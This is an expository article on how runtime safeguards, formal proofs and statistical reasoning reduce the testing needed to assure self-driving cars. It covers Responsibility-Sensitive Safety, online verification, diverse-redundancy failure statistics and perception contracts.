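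Testers can reduce the number of combinations again by checking the premises separately. If detection depends only on distance, light, rain and height, it needs its own grid of 625 combinations. The two grids together have 1,250, because the sizes of separate grids are added instead of multiplied. But the split is valid only if detection does not depend on anything else. If the car's speed blurs the image, speed becomes a fifth parameter of the detection grid and the total rises to 3,750. The developer therefore needs evidence for leaving out each parameter, just as for the premises.

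### Fewer scenarios, safer tests and less retesting

Developers say that safeguards reduce testing in three ways, which are easy to confuse. The grid example illustrates one of them, a reduction in the number of scenarios to test, which is possible only if there is a proof.

A safeguard can also make tests safer to run without reducing the number needed. Hobbs and colleagues say one practical benefit is that engineers can try a new control program on real hardware without putting the machine at risk. This can matter a lot to a team with one expensive prototype, and a safeguard without any proof may provide the same benefit.

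The remaining saving comes when the primary controller changes. The proof doesn't refer to that controller, so the change doesn't affect its validity. Hobbs and colleagues note that the safety proof also gets no harder as the primary controller grows more complex. For a company that updates its driving software every month, this saving may matter more than the one from the smaller grid. Repeating the full grid for each of twelve updates would take 4.7 million runs a year, compared with 625 runs done once. The company still has to repeat its performance tests, since a new controller may drive worse or trigger the safeguard more often. It also has to confirm that the update didn't affect the safeguard or its premises, which is less obvious when the update consists of retraining.

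Hobbs and colleagues want safeguards to increase confidence in a system's safety, but they say that developers still need some confidence in the primary controller itself.

### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), of the driving-technology company Mobileye, tried to replace road testing with proof. They put the death rate for human drivers at one per million hours and argued that society would want machines to be a thousand times safer. Showing this by road testing would take about 30 billion miles, and the testing would have to start again if a developer changed one line of the planning software.

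They did not expect simulated miles to help. A simulator that correctly predicts one planner's accident rate may be wrong about the next, because the new planner may behave oddly and confuse human drivers in a way the simulator does not model. They also doubted scenario testing, because developers can fit a system to the test scenarios.

Their alternative, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, turns five common-sense rules into mathematics, including that a car must not cut in recklessly and must be careful where it cannot see. For each kind of encounter, the model defines a safe distance and a "proper response", such as braking at a set minimum rate once the distance becomes too short. *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (2023) fits this into the Simplex design, with the ordinary driving software as the primary controller, the proper response as the backup controller,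 and the safe distance as the basis for switching between them. Control returns to the primary controller only once the distance exceeds the safe distance by some margin.

The proof reduces the test space most by treating other road users one at a time. Each one limits the car's acceleration, and the car follows the strictest limit. A second pedestrian, who multiplied the earlier grid by 125, now adds just one more limit to the calculation. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues had to choose their rules carefully to make this possible. If a car also had to speed up whenever another car approached fast from behind, that rule could conflict with braking for the car in front, and the proof would have to cover all the vehicles together.

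The proven guarantee is that the car never *causes* a collision. It can't cover every collision, because a car surrounded by others on a motorway can't stop them from hitting it. The three write that avoiding such positions would mean staying in the parking lot. They therefore formalise the legal duty of care, under which a driver may make reasonable assumptions about other people.

This guarantee still allows some serious accidents. At 30 m/s, a car that can brake at 10 m/s² needs 45 metres to stop, and drivers on motorways often follow more closely than that. If the car in front swerves at the last moment around a stationary vehicle, the car behind may have no room to swerve and may crash. Under the model, the car behind is not responsible, because it could assume that the car in front was itself keeping a safe distance. A car may also drive at normal speed past a pedestrian waiting at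 a red light, and is not responsible if the pedestrian steps out too late for it to stop.

The model is therefore more useful for assigning blame than for predicting harm. Estimating how many people the cars will injure still requires finding out how often others break the assumptions, which the proof cannot show. The proof also doesn't cover sensing errors, which Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues address separately with redundant sensors.

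### Hills, ice and worn brakes

The safe distance depends on how hard each car can brake, which is difficult to know on a real road. Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019) analyzed the physics in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*. Intel, which was using the model in a test fleet with Mobileye, paid for the research and employed one of the three.

Slope is a simple case. The car in the earlier braking example needed 47 metres to stop from 20 m/s. On a 10% downhill gradient, gravity cancels about 1 m/s² of its braking, so it needs about 54 metres even if every other premise holds. In a bend, the tyres use part of their grip to turn the car and have less left for braking. Brakes also fade as they heat up and work badly after driving through a puddle.

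The vehicle in front causes the opposite problem, since it may stop faster than expected. Its owner may have fitted better brakes or tyres, and some tyres grip so well that a proof cannot assume a maximum friction without restricting which tyres people may buy. In snow, the vehicle in front may brake on a cleared track while the one behind, slightly to the side, slides on ice. An average measurement of the road's grip would not show the difference.

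A car designed for the worst case in every respect would keep a following distance too long to be practical in good weather. Koopman and colleagues calculated following distances for two cars that both travel at 25 m/s (90 km/h). If the rear car can brake at 0.6 g or more (g being the acceleration of gravity, 9.8 m/s²) and the front car at no more than 1 g, the rear car needs a gap of 40.5 metres. If the rear car is on ice and the front car may stop almost instantly, it needs 727 metres.

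They also found a different kind of error, in the distance formula itself. The formula compares where the two cars would stop. If the rear car has better brakes, it can hit the front car on the way, even when its calculated stopping point is short of the front car's. For example, a car at 30 m/s follows a lorry at 20 m/s, and the car brakes at 8 m/s² and the lorry at no more than 3 m/s². If the car accelerates at 2 m/s² during a half-second delay before braking, the formula gives a safe distance of 8.6 metres. The car actually needs 21.3 metres, because the gap is smallest while both are still moving.

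The original proof excludes this case only through an assumption, made in the middle of the derivation, that the rear car's braking is weaker than the front car's. The stated result does not mention this assumption, so a tester who worked from the result alone would have counted the scenario as covered. Checking the proof for premises missing from the stated result is therefore one of the jobs that a guarantee adds.

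Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues had already replied in part. They acknowledged that the proof fails if the front car brakes harder than assumed, and proposed that regulators set reasonable values, which could differ for wet roads, ice and snow. These values would determine what a car may assume, and so who is to blame, but they would not help a car that is using the dry-road values when it reaches a patch of ice.

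Koopman and colleagues divide the operational design domain into many small regions, called micro-ODDs, each with narrow limits on conditions such as grip and slope. Each region has its own proof and safe distances, and the car switches between regions as conditions change. Testers can then physically test the worst case in each region. The table of braking strengths used to calculate the two distances has 42 cells, so testers would need to run 42 such tests at that speed. Five speed ranges for each car would give 25 combinations and 1,050 tests in total, which is still manageable.

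The uncertainty moves to the choice of region. The proof for dry asphalt is sound, but the car must know that it is on dry asphalt and switch to another region before the road changes. Koopman and colleagues suggest that a car should switch before it reaches a bridge in near-freezing weather, and that it might test its own brakes from time to time. They leave the mathematics of switching to future work. Their reply keeps the proof valid but adds a difficult test. Someone has to drive the car over a great many surfaces to measure how often, and for how long, it misjudges the road.

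### Checking each plan on the road

Another line of work does the checking in the car as it drives instead of on a test track. In *An Online Verification Framework for Motion Planning of Self-driving Vehicles*, Pek, Koschi and Althoff observe that no two traffic situations are alike, so developers would have an impractical number to verify even after sorting them into groups. Their system instead verifies each planned trajectory just before the car drives it, so developers don't have to foresee every situation.

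The method builds on online reachability analysis, which Althoff and Dolan tried in test drives at Carnegie Mellon University (*Online Verification of Automated Road Vehicles Using Reachability Analysis*, 2014). *Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents* (Pek, Manzinger and colleagues, 2020) applied it to city traffic. The goal is "legal safety", which means that the car never causes an accident, whatever other road users do within the traffic rules. If a trajectory fails the check, the car follows a fallback plan. In tests on critical situations recorded in real traffic, the car drove only safe trajectories, even with a planner that was unaware of other road users.

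The experiment with the blind planner comes closer than anything else in these studies to directly testing the narrowing argument. A guarantee that covers every primary controller should hold even for a terrible one, and in this experiment it did. The experiment gives much less information about the premises. The guarantee does not cover drivers who run red lights, and the recordings can't show how common such drivers are because they were chosen for being critical. A press release from the Technical University of Munich, *Security software for autonomous vehicles*, quotes Althoff as saying that the safeguard did not reduce driving performance, again based on simulations.

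In a separate paper, Pek agreed that online verification reduces the effort of certification but listed three reasons why existing methods were not ready for use on roads. They were too slow for planners that produce a new plan twenty times a second or more. They could not rule out collisions for every plan and every traffic situation over unlimited time. Many also had no alternative plan when they detected a danger. The fallback plans in the 2020 system address the third problem.

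*Online Verification Concept for Autonomous Vehicles* (Stahl et al., 2020) proposes a way to approve driving software that changes often and may contain AI. A "Supervisor" checks the planner's output against a list of features that contribute to safe operation. Because the Supervisor does not depend on how the planner works, a new version of the planner can run under the same Supervisor. The concept assumes that the perceived surroundings and the friction limits are correct, and it keeps scenario tests and field tests in the approval process. Stahl and Diermeyer later applied the idea to the planner of an autonomous race car in "Online verification enabling approval of driving functions" (cited in the survey *Autonomous Vehicles on the Edge*, 2022). A race car drives close to the limit of its grip, so an error in the friction limit that would go unnoticed on a city street could put it off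 the track.

Some safeguards of this type cover more rules but prove less. *REDriver* (Sun, Poskitt and colleagues, 2024) expresses a large part of Chinese traffic law in temporal logic, including when a car may pass a red light and when it must use its fog lights. It predicts whether Apollo, an open-source autopilot, is about to break one of these rules, and if so changes the planned trajectory as little as it can. In simulated scenarios where Apollo had broken the law, violations were much less frequent with REDriver. But REDriver prevents violations only "whenever possible", so testers cannot drop any scenario, because prevention might not be possible in it.

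### Safe commands that fail the mission

The 2026 study *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* tests how a safeguard for driving safety handles other failures. In the study, a faulty planner issued commands, such as skipping a checkpoint, that can make a mission fail without causing a collision. The table gives average rates over the 108 runs of each configuration.

| Configuration | Mission success | Detection of mission faults | Restricted-region violations |
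|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | 0.44 | 0 | 0.31 |
| Monitor of the current mission state | 0.44 | 0.41 | 0.29 |
| Predictive monitor for driving safety | 0.48 | 0 | 0.31 |
| Collision-avoidance program (ORCA) | 0.40 | 0 | 0.41 |
| Simplex safeguard for driving safety | 0.44 | 0 | 0.31 |
| Predictive monitor for safety and mission | 0.73 | 0.59 | 0.15 |

The success rates from 0.40 to 0.48 are indistinguishable, given a margin of error of about 0.09. The safeguards for driving safety were not designed to detect mission faults and detected none. The monitor of the current mission state detected faults, but often too late to save the mission. A smaller trial used a controller that had learned to drive on motorways by trial and error. The controller completed 28% of its missions alone, 25% with a Simplex safeguard and 75% with the mission-level monitor.

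The mission-level monitor isn't backed by a proof. It predicts a limited number of steps ahead and rejects a command if the prediction breaks a rule, so it improves the results without removing any scenario from the mission tests. It also adds a setting to test, the number of steps it predicts. With only one or two steps, the car completed little more than half its missions and switched to the backup controller about 16 times per run. With four, it completed 72% and switched about five times per run. In runs without faults, the monitor rejected 1% to 11% of sound commands, depending on the number of steps.

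The backup controller needs its own tests because it could not prevent the failure of the 30 missions that still failed. It had taken over in all of them, slowing the car and keeping it in its lane. In 24 of the 30, the car also failed on driving safety. Dense traffic played a part in 21, so a tester with limited time would do well to start with dense traffic.

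## How much testing does an imperfect safeguard save?

A safeguard with a proof can still fail if one of its premises is false or its code contains a mistake. It may save many tests all the same, because the car now causes harm only when the primary controller and the safeguard both fail. An occasion on which the controller would cause harm unless the safeguard acted is called a demand. For a randomly chosen scenario,

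P(harm) = P(controller fails) × P(safeguard fails, given that the controller failed).

The right-hand side multiplies the demand rate by the share of demands that the safeguard misses. The safeguard's coverage is the share of demands on which it prevents the harm.

Suppose the car is allowed to cause harm in at most one scenario in a million. Showing this with 95% confidence by testing the whole car takes about 3 million failure-free runs. A developer could instead show that demands on the safeguard arise in at most one scenario in a thousand, and that the safeguard misses at most one demand in a thousand. These rates multiply to one in a million, but each claim takes only about 3,000 tests to support.

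If a developer has 95% confidence in each of two claims, confidence in their product can be as low as 90%. Each claim leaves a 5% doubt, so the chance that at least one is wrong can be as high as 10%. Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, quote the rule "multiply the claims and add the doubts". To get 95% overall, the developer can test each claim to 97.5%, which takes about 3,700 tests per claim. The total of 7,400 is still only a four-hundredth of 3 million.

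The developer can also split the target unevenly. The table gives approximate numbers of tests at 95% confidence per claim.

| Demands missed, at most | Demands to test | Demand rate allowed | Controller runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 30 | 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 |
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 1 in 100 | 300 |

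### Weak safeguards and rare demands

The saving shrinks quickly if the safeguard is weak. If the controller fails in one scenario in a thousand and the safeguard misses one in ten of those failures, the car causes harm in one scenario in ten thousand, a hundred times the target. To meet the target with this safeguard, the developer would have to show that the controller fails at most once in 100,000 scenarios, which takes 300,000 runs.

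Even with a strong safeguard, the saving disappears if the tester waits for demands to arise naturally. At one demand per thousand runs, 3,000 demands take 3 million runs, as many as testing the whole car takes. A better controller makes the wait longer. If it fails once in 100,000 scenarios, 3,000 demands take 300 million runs.

Testers therefore create demands by deliberately causing failures, which is called fault injection. They might make the controller accelerate towards an obstacle or remove a pedestrian from the data it receives. *Testing Self-Adaptive Software with Probabilistic Guarantees on Performance Metrics* (Mandrioli and Maggio, 2020) uses a similar method for software that adapts to changing conditions. In its web application example, servers fail at random moments, and the tester measures how long the software takes to recover. The tester could then conclude, with 95% confidence,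 that the average recovery time is under 42 seconds in 97% of cases. The number of tests does not depend on how complicated the software's interaction with its surroundings is.

Such a result holds for the mix of failures that the tester generated. A tester who injects faults at random moments will mostly test the safeguard on clear roads in good light, because most driving happens there. The controller's own failures may come mostly at night or in heavy rain, where the safeguard also has more trouble. The measured coverage would then be too high.

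### Why failures coincide

The best-known evidence that separately written programs fail on the same inputs is an experiment that John Knight and Nancy Leveson published in 1986. Working alone, 27 students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program from the same specification. The program had to read simulated radar data and decide whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. After passing 200 acceptance tests, each program ran on the same million random inputs.

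Of the 27 programs, 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the inputs, and six of those never failed. Two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, compared with about 126 expected if they had failed independently.

Some pairs were far worse than that average. One program from Virginia failed on 323 of the million inputs, and one from Irvine failed on 936, including all 323 of those. If the Irvine program had been the safeguard for the Virginia program, multiplying their failure rates would have predicted one joint failure in 3.3 million inputs, but the actual rate was about one in 3,100.

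The students had made the same mistakes, often in geometry, without copying from each other. For example, three points lie on a straight line if the angle at one of them is either 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student overlooked the 180-degree case.

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI coding agents in place of students. They tested 48 programs in three programming languages, written by agents based on models from several companies. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of a million inputs. If the programs had failed independently, the expected number would have been 115. Most of the faulty programs failed on two of the specification's fifteen conditions, which both involve fitting three points inside a circle. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, which is not always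 the smallest circle that contains them.

Combining programs still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 to 131, when Ron and colleagues took the majority answer of every possible group of three. However, more than half of the original average came from a single program with 10,469 failures, whose wrong answers any two sound programs can outvote. Voting could not correct a mistake that two programs in a group shared, and the worst groups still failed on 419 inputs.

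Failures can coincide even when no two programs contain the same mistake, because some scenarios are harder than others. Suppose 1% of scenarios are hard, and in those the controller fails 10% of the time and the safeguard would fail 10% of the time, independently of each other. Neither fails in the other scenarios. Each then has an overall failure rate of one in a thousand. Both fail in 1% of the hard scenarios, or one in ten thousand of all scenarios, which is a hundred times the product of their overall rates.

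The controller fails only in hard scenarios, where the safeguard misses one demand in ten. Testing the safeguard in randomly chosen scenarios would have given a miss rate of one in a thousand. Both rates are correct, but the formula for harm uses the rate on demands.

In general, let θ_A be the controller's chance of failing in a given scenario and θ_B the safeguard's. Both vary from scenario to scenario, and the chance that both fail in a random one is

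P(both fail) = p_A × p_B + Cov(θ_A, θ_B),

where p_A and p_B are the overall failure rates. The covariance, Cov, is positive if the two tend to find the same scenarios hard. It is negative if the safeguard is at its best where the controller is at its worst, and in that case the combination is better than the product suggests. Littlewood and Rushby point out that engineers usually do not know the covariance and cannot easily estimate it.

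Measuring how often the system and its safeguard fail together, with enough precision, would take as much testing as the measurement was meant to replace. To show that joint failures occur in no more than one scenario in a million, a tester would have to run about 3 million scenarios without one. Butler and Finelli likewise conclude in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify the assumption of independence at the very low failure rates that life-critical software needs.

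### A safeguard that may be perfect

Littlewood and Rushby avoid the covariance by assigning a probability to the claim that the safeguard is perfect, meaning that it has no design fault that could ever make it fail on a demand. They started from the shutdown system of Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station, where either of two channels can shut down the reactor. The primary channel runs on about 100,000 lines of code, too many for anyone to claim that they contain no faults, so its target was at most one failure in a thousand demands. The secondary channel is hard-wired and much simpler, so an engineer might plausibly claim that it is perfect. That claim needs a probability because the engineer could be wrong.

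In a car, the primary controller corresponds to the complex channel and the safeguard to the simple one. The car causes harm only if both fail, and the safeguard can fail only if it is imperfect. So the chance of harm is at most the chance that the controller fails and the safeguard is imperfect.

The controller failing and the safeguard being imperfect are independent events, for given values of their probabilities. Any fault in the safeguard has been there since engineers built it, so it is present in every scenario. Fog may make the controller more likely to fail, but it doesn't change whether the safeguard has a fault. Multiplying the two probabilities therefore gives an upper bound on the chance of harm, even if some scenarios are much harder than others. If the controller fails in one scenario in a thousand and the safeguard has a 1% chance of being imperfect, the chance of harm is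 at most one in 100,000.

The result pessimistically assumes that an imperfect safeguard fails on every demand. In practice, a safeguard with one obscure fault would fail far less often, but the calculation doesn't account for this.

A probability of imperfection can be understood as the share of faulty programs among all those that engineers might have built and checked in the same way for the same task. Littlewood and Rushby would support a low probability with a formal specification that captures the safety requirement, a machine-checked proof that the code meets it, and tests without a failure. They suggest that values between one in a hundred and one in ten thousand are credible. A proof alone does not establish perfection, because the specification may be wrong. Even one test failure invalidates the claim, and they say that the developer must then replace the whole channel.

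This approach greatly reduces the need to create demands. The developer tests the controller in ordinary scenarios and relies mainly on proof and inspection for the safeguard. But the figures for imperfection are judgements, and Littlewood and Rushby acknowledged in 2012 that nobody had experience assessing them.

They also add a probability for causes that could defeat both channels at once, such as a misunderstood requirement. Assessors of British nuclear systems are advised not to claim a value below one in 100,000 for this probability. In their worked example, the complex channel fails on one demand in a thousand and the simple one has a 1% chance of imperfection. Multiplying these gives one in 100,000, and adding another one in 100,000 for common causes brings the total to two in 100,000. That is twenty times the target of one in a million, and no improvement to either channel could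 bring the total below the one in 100,000 added for common causes.

They describe such a common cause on an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London in February 2005. Two engines stopped because their tanks were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. The fuel-control computer in charge was giving the right commands, but a fault kept them from reaching the pumps. A separate device monitored the fuel level, but the aircraft's warning computer ignored its alarm unless both fuel-control computers had failed. The designers were mistaken about when a control computer counts as healthy, and that mistake disabled both the control and the warning.

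Common causes can also affect the assessor's judgement. If the controller fails in testing, the assessor may wonder whether the developers understood the requirements, and so lose confidence in the safeguard too. This can happen even when the failures themselves are independent. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2017) studied this problem.

Where a simple monitor watches a working system, as in a car, Littlewood and Rushby replace the term for common causes with one for shared mechanisms, chiefly sensors. They think good design can make this term small. What the monitor checks still matters. On an American Airlines A300 in May 1997, a monitor treated any roll faster than 40 degrees per second as a sign of faulty data. The aircraft had stalled and was actually rolling that fast, so the monitor triggered a reset that blanked the pilots' displays while they were trying to recover. The monitor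 had worked as specified, so it could have been perfect in Littlewood and Rushby's sense. How well a measured quantity indicates the real danger varies between situations, so they treat it as a matter of reliability, for which a claim of perfection makes no sense.

### Do redundant sensors reduce the data needed?

The ordinary rules for joint failures therefore apply to sensors again. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues claim in their paper on Responsibility-Sensitive Safety that redundant sensing reduces the data needed to validate a car's perception. A calculation shows how large the saving could be.

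If the car is allowed one dangerous sensing error in a billion observations, testing a single sensing system would take about 3 billion error-free observations. Suppose instead that the car has three systems, based on cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distances with laser light), and accepts whatever at least two of them report. If each has an error rate of p and they err independently, two or more err together at a rate of about 3p². Each system is then allowed one error in about 55,000 observations, which takes only about 164,000 error-free observations to test.

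Most of the saving remains even with a fair amount of dependence between the systems' errors. If pairs of systems err together a hundred times as often as independence predicts, each system needs an error rate ten times lower, and the test takes 1.6 million observations, which is still a tiny fraction of 3 billion.

But the developer has to know how strong the dependence is, and cannot learn this by testing the three systems separately. If all three always erred at the same moments, each could pass its test and the car would still make a dangerous error once in 55,000 observations, about 18,000 times too often. To rule this out by experiment, the developer would have to count how often the radar errs when the cameras err. If the two are independent, the radar errs no more often at those moments than at any others. Confirming this takes 164,000 camera errors, and collecting them takes 9 billion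 observations, three times as many as the direct test.

The claim therefore needs other evidence that the errors rarely coincide. Some comes from physics, since darkness blinds a camera but not a radar. There is less reason for confidence in the software that processes the sensor data, because it may have been trained on the same labelled scenes or may depend on the same clock and map. Littlewood and Rushby warn that sensor processing can be a single point of failure in a system whose other parts are duplicated. Their example is an accident to an Airbus A330 near Learmonth, Australia, in October 2008, which they attribute to a poor algorithm for removing spikes from sensor data.

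### Giving credit for earlier evidence

A developer with a proven safeguard has some reason to expect a low failure rate before testing the car. The formula for failure-free runs doesn't include this prior knowledge, but Bayesian inference can. The assessor states how likely each possible failure rate is before the test, then updates these probabilities with the results.

An assessor can rarely justify a probability for every possible failure rate, and when the data contain few or no failures, the unjustified probabilities can determine the answer. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, therefore use conservative Bayesian inference. The assessor states only one belief, for example 90% confidence that the car has reached a certain engineering goal. Many sets of probabilities fit this belief, and the method uses the one that gives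 the least favourable result.

Let p be the highest acceptable failure rate, ε the engineering goal, θ the prior confidence that the car has reached the goal, and C the confidence required after the test. If there are no failures, the least favourable case is that a good car only just reaches the goal and a bad one is only just over the limit, because such cars are the hardest to tell apart. From the theorem of Zhao and colleagues, the number of miles needed is then about

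n = ln[C(1 − θ) / ((1 − C)θ)] / (p − ε).

They compare their method with the RAND study by Kalra and Paddock, in which a car needed 275 million miles without a death to show it was as safe as human drivers. One engineering goal they mention is a death rate one hundredth that of human drivers. If the assessor is 90% confident before testing that the car has reached this goal, the formula gives 69 million miles, a quarter of the RAND figure. At 50% confidence, it gives 273 million, almost no saving. At 10%, it gives 476 million, more than the ordinary formula requires.

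At 95% prior confidence, the formula requires no driving, because the assessor already has the required confidence. The result depends heavily on whether that prior confidence is justified. Zhao and colleagues suggest that it could come partly from simple safety subsystems that do not use machine learning, such as one that brings the car to a safe stop, because engineers can verify these by conventional methods. They would start from the share of similar systems, verified in a similar way, that turned out to be free of safety faults after long use.

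With 90% prior confidence, a single death raises the requirement from 69 million miles to about 1.6 billion. The ordinary formula, adjusted for one death, gives about 435 million. The requirement rises so much because the method has to allow for the possibility that good cars almost never cause a death, in which case a death is strong evidence that this car is not a good one. Zhao and colleagues give one death in 10¹⁵ miles as an example of the lowest rate that current vehicle technology allows, because a tyre or an engine can always fail.

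*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* also describes the method as a way to make road testing feasible, but adds that the test miles must come from the same software version that the claim is about.

Bloomfield and Rushby use the same kind of inference to gather evidence in stages over a system's working life. If nothing else is known about a system, n hours without a failure give only about an even chance of another n. They say that with 95% prior confidence that the system has no faults, n failure-free hours make another 10n likely. A developer who needs confidence in the first 100,000 hours of service can therefore begin service after 10,000 failure-free hours of testing, and the first year's experience then supports the claim for the next year. Koopman objected to this approach when it relies only on tests and accumulated experience, but he accepts it when there is justified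 prior confidence. He also pointed out that it exposes early users to more risk than later ones. Bloomfield and Rushby agree, but consider this ethical if the risk in the first year is already tolerable.

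## What remains of the guarantee when the safeguard relies on learned components?

In the braking example, the safeguard had to intervene while the obstacle was at least 47 metres away. If the measured distance can be wrong by up to 2 metres, the safeguard can intervene at a measured 49 metres, and the proof still holds.

No margin can compensate when the detector, the learned component that lists nearby people and vehicles, misses a pedestrian. The detector reports no distance for that person, so the safeguard checks each command as if the road were empty and lets it through. Late detection is nearly as bad. If the detector first reports the pedestrian at 30 metres, the car may still be travelling at 14 m/s (51 km/h) when it hits them. In both cases a premise of the proof is false, so the proof does not apply.

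The guarantee must assume that the detector reports every person in the car's path who is 47 metres away or closer, with an error of at most 2 metres. Light, weather and clothing affect detection, so testing this assumption brings them back into the test space. Adding clothing and posture to the earlier detection grid, at five levels each, would raise it from 625 combinations to 15,625, and five levels would only roughly represent the range of clothing people wear.

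These failures are also hard to notice on the road. *TRIM* (2026), which proposes a monitor for lidar-based detectors, points out that the planning software gets no sign when the detector misses an object. In one test from *Taming Silent Failures* (2025), a detector missed a pedestrian for 12 frames in a row because of glare, although the person was clearly visible before and after. At ten frames a second, a car travelling at 20 m/s covers 24 metres in that time.

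The premise has to cover tracking as well as detection, because a car can detect a person and still hit them. In March 2018, a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian who was walking a bicycle in Arizona. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, the car's radar had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the perception software kept changing its classification of her between vehicle, bicycle, "other" and "unknown", and never established where she was heading.

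Many perception errors do little harm. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues, 2026) rates a missed object by how hard the car would have to brake for it, and a phantom object by how much speed the car loses. On two public driving datasets, 65% to 93% of the errors fell below the paper's thresholds for criticality. Testers can use such ratings to decide which errors to study first, but Kaul and colleagues say the ratings do not replace safety tests of the complete system.

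### Relying on learned components as little as possible

In the June 2025 version of their report, Bloomfield and Rushby argue that a safety case should trust learned components as little as possible. They would rely instead on simpler safeguards ("guards") that engineers can build and check by conventional methods.

Some autonomous systems can have a safeguard with no learned components. If an unmanned aircraft is safe as long as it stays inside a set block of airspace, a conventional navigation system can detect when it is about to leave, and a conventional guidance system can turn it back. Designers can sometimes change the task to make such a safeguard possible, for example by giving an autonomous shuttle bus its own track instead of a lane in traffic.

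On a public road, a guard has to know where people and vehicles are. According to the survey *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024), some essential perception tasks can only be solved with machine learning. A conventional guard might use radar and brake for anything solid ahead, but Bloomfield and Rushby object that forward collisions are only one kind of accident. They cite tests in which current automatic braking systems did nothing to prevent sideways collisions at intersections. They also object that emergency braking is abrupt, and that the primary controller may have to avoid safe manoeuvres that would trigger it. They therefore accept that many guards will need learned perception, and propose three ways to limit how much depends on it.

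One approach is diversity between the safeguard and the primary controller. The safeguard can have its own sensors, or separate software that processes the same sensor data. Its task can also be simpler. The primary controller has to determine whether an object is a cyclist and where the cyclist is looking, whereas the safeguard could treat everything as an unidentified object with a wide safety zone around it. Bloomfield and Rushby expect diversity to help, but they see no feasible way to prove that the two systems fail independently, a problem they see with any pair of systems that may fail together.

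Another approach is layered defence, borrowed from nuclear power stations. The normal control system runs the plant, a limitation system keeps it within safe bounds, and a shutdown system stops it if both fail. In a car, a safeguard with learned perception would sit between the primary controller and a conventional emergency brake. Suppose the primary controller classifies an object ahead as a cardboard box and prepares to drive over it. The emergency brake would stop the car hard at the last moment, but the safeguard, which registers only an obstruction, could change lanes well before that. The safeguard need not be highly reliable, because it only has to make emergency stops rare enough for passengers to tolerate.

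Bloomfield and Rushby also recommend narrow operating conditions, based on the micro-ODDs of Koopman and colleagues. A car could have several conventional guards, such as radar with emergency braking for dense traffic and longer-range cameras with speed control for motorways. The car must then recognise which conditions it is in. Bloomfield and Rushby think this task may be simple enough to do without machine learning.

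The table gives their assessment of the main arrangements. "Assurable" means engineers can justify claiming that failures will stay below a stated rate.

| Arrangement | Assessment |
|---|---|
| The safeguard uses the primary controller's learned perception | Not assurable |
| The safeguard has its own learned perception | Not assurable |
| Several learned perception systems build one shared picture of the surroundings | Weakly assurable |
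| A shared picture of this kind, plus a conventional backup guard | Assurable |

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety and REDriver, as Bloomfield and Rushby describe them, use the first arrangement. If the perception system misses a pedestrian, so does the safeguard. In the last arrangement, the strong claim covers only the hazards that the backup guard can detect and prevent. For a car, that may leave out many of the hazards at an intersection.

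Similarly, the example in *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) allows machine learning in a sensor but not in the guards, because learning could make the guards' behaviour impossible to verify.

Other researchers try to justify confidence in the learned component itself, through careful training, restrictions on its behaviour and automated analysis. Bloomfield and Rushby call this the "trustworthiness" perspective and their own the "dependability" perspective. A network is robust if small changes to an image do not change its output. They object that methods for proving robustness work only for fairly simple networks, not for a car's object detector. A robust detector could also be consistently wrong. They regard the two perspectives as ends of a spectrum and say that cars need both, because a car's guards will probably contain learned perception. The methods below are meant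 to provide evidence about that perception.

### Perception contracts

A perception contract states how far a perception system's output may be from the truth. Sayan Mitra and his colleagues at the University of Illinois developed the idea. Let x be the true state of the system, e the environment (such as the light and the weather), and o(x, e) the output of the perception system. A contract M assigns to each state x a set M(x) of permitted outputs, and it must meet two conditions:

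- conformance: o(x, e) is in M(x) for every state and every environment that the contract covers
- correctness: the system stays safe if the controller receives any outputs that the contract permits

For the car, M could permit any reading within 2 metres of the true distance. The proof with the 49-metre threshold then establishes correctness. Conformance concerns only the detector, so testers can check it on labelled images without driving the car. A hundred thousand images cost far less than a hundred thousand test runs.

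Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Refining Perception Contracts*, built contracts from data for a simulated aircraft that lands by camera. A neural network finds key points on the runway, and a geometric calculation turns them into the aircraft's position. The researchers varied the brightness of the surroundings and the angle of the sun. To choose the number of samples, they used Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a measured proportion is likely to be from the true one:

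n = ln(1/δ) / 2ε².

Here ε is the tolerated gap between the measured and true rates of conformance, and δ is the chance that the actual gap is larger than ε. For ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.001, n is about 34,500, and they used 40,000.

Their algorithm fits a contract to the samples and calculates every position the aircraft could reach if the perception system satisfied it. If some positions are outside the safe approach path, the algorithm divides the starting positions into smaller groups, drops the lighting conditions under which perception is worst, and tries again. After 12 rounds, it had found a contract and a set of lighting conditions under which the landing was provably safe, as long as the perception system satisfied the contract.

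Some of the excluded conditions would have been hard to guess. At near-normal brightness, glare from the sun at certain angles kept the network from finding the runway's key points, but in dimmer surroundings, the sun at the same angles helped. A tester who varied brightness and sun angle one at a time could have missed this.

The aircraft landed safely in all 30 simulations under the permitted conditions and failed in 8 of 10 under the excluded ones. In a second study, a simulated drone flew safely through a course of gates in all 20 runs under permitted light and fog, and failed in 19 of 20 under other conditions. The algorithm is therefore good at finding the conditions in which a vision system should not operate, which gives testers a much better idea of where to look.

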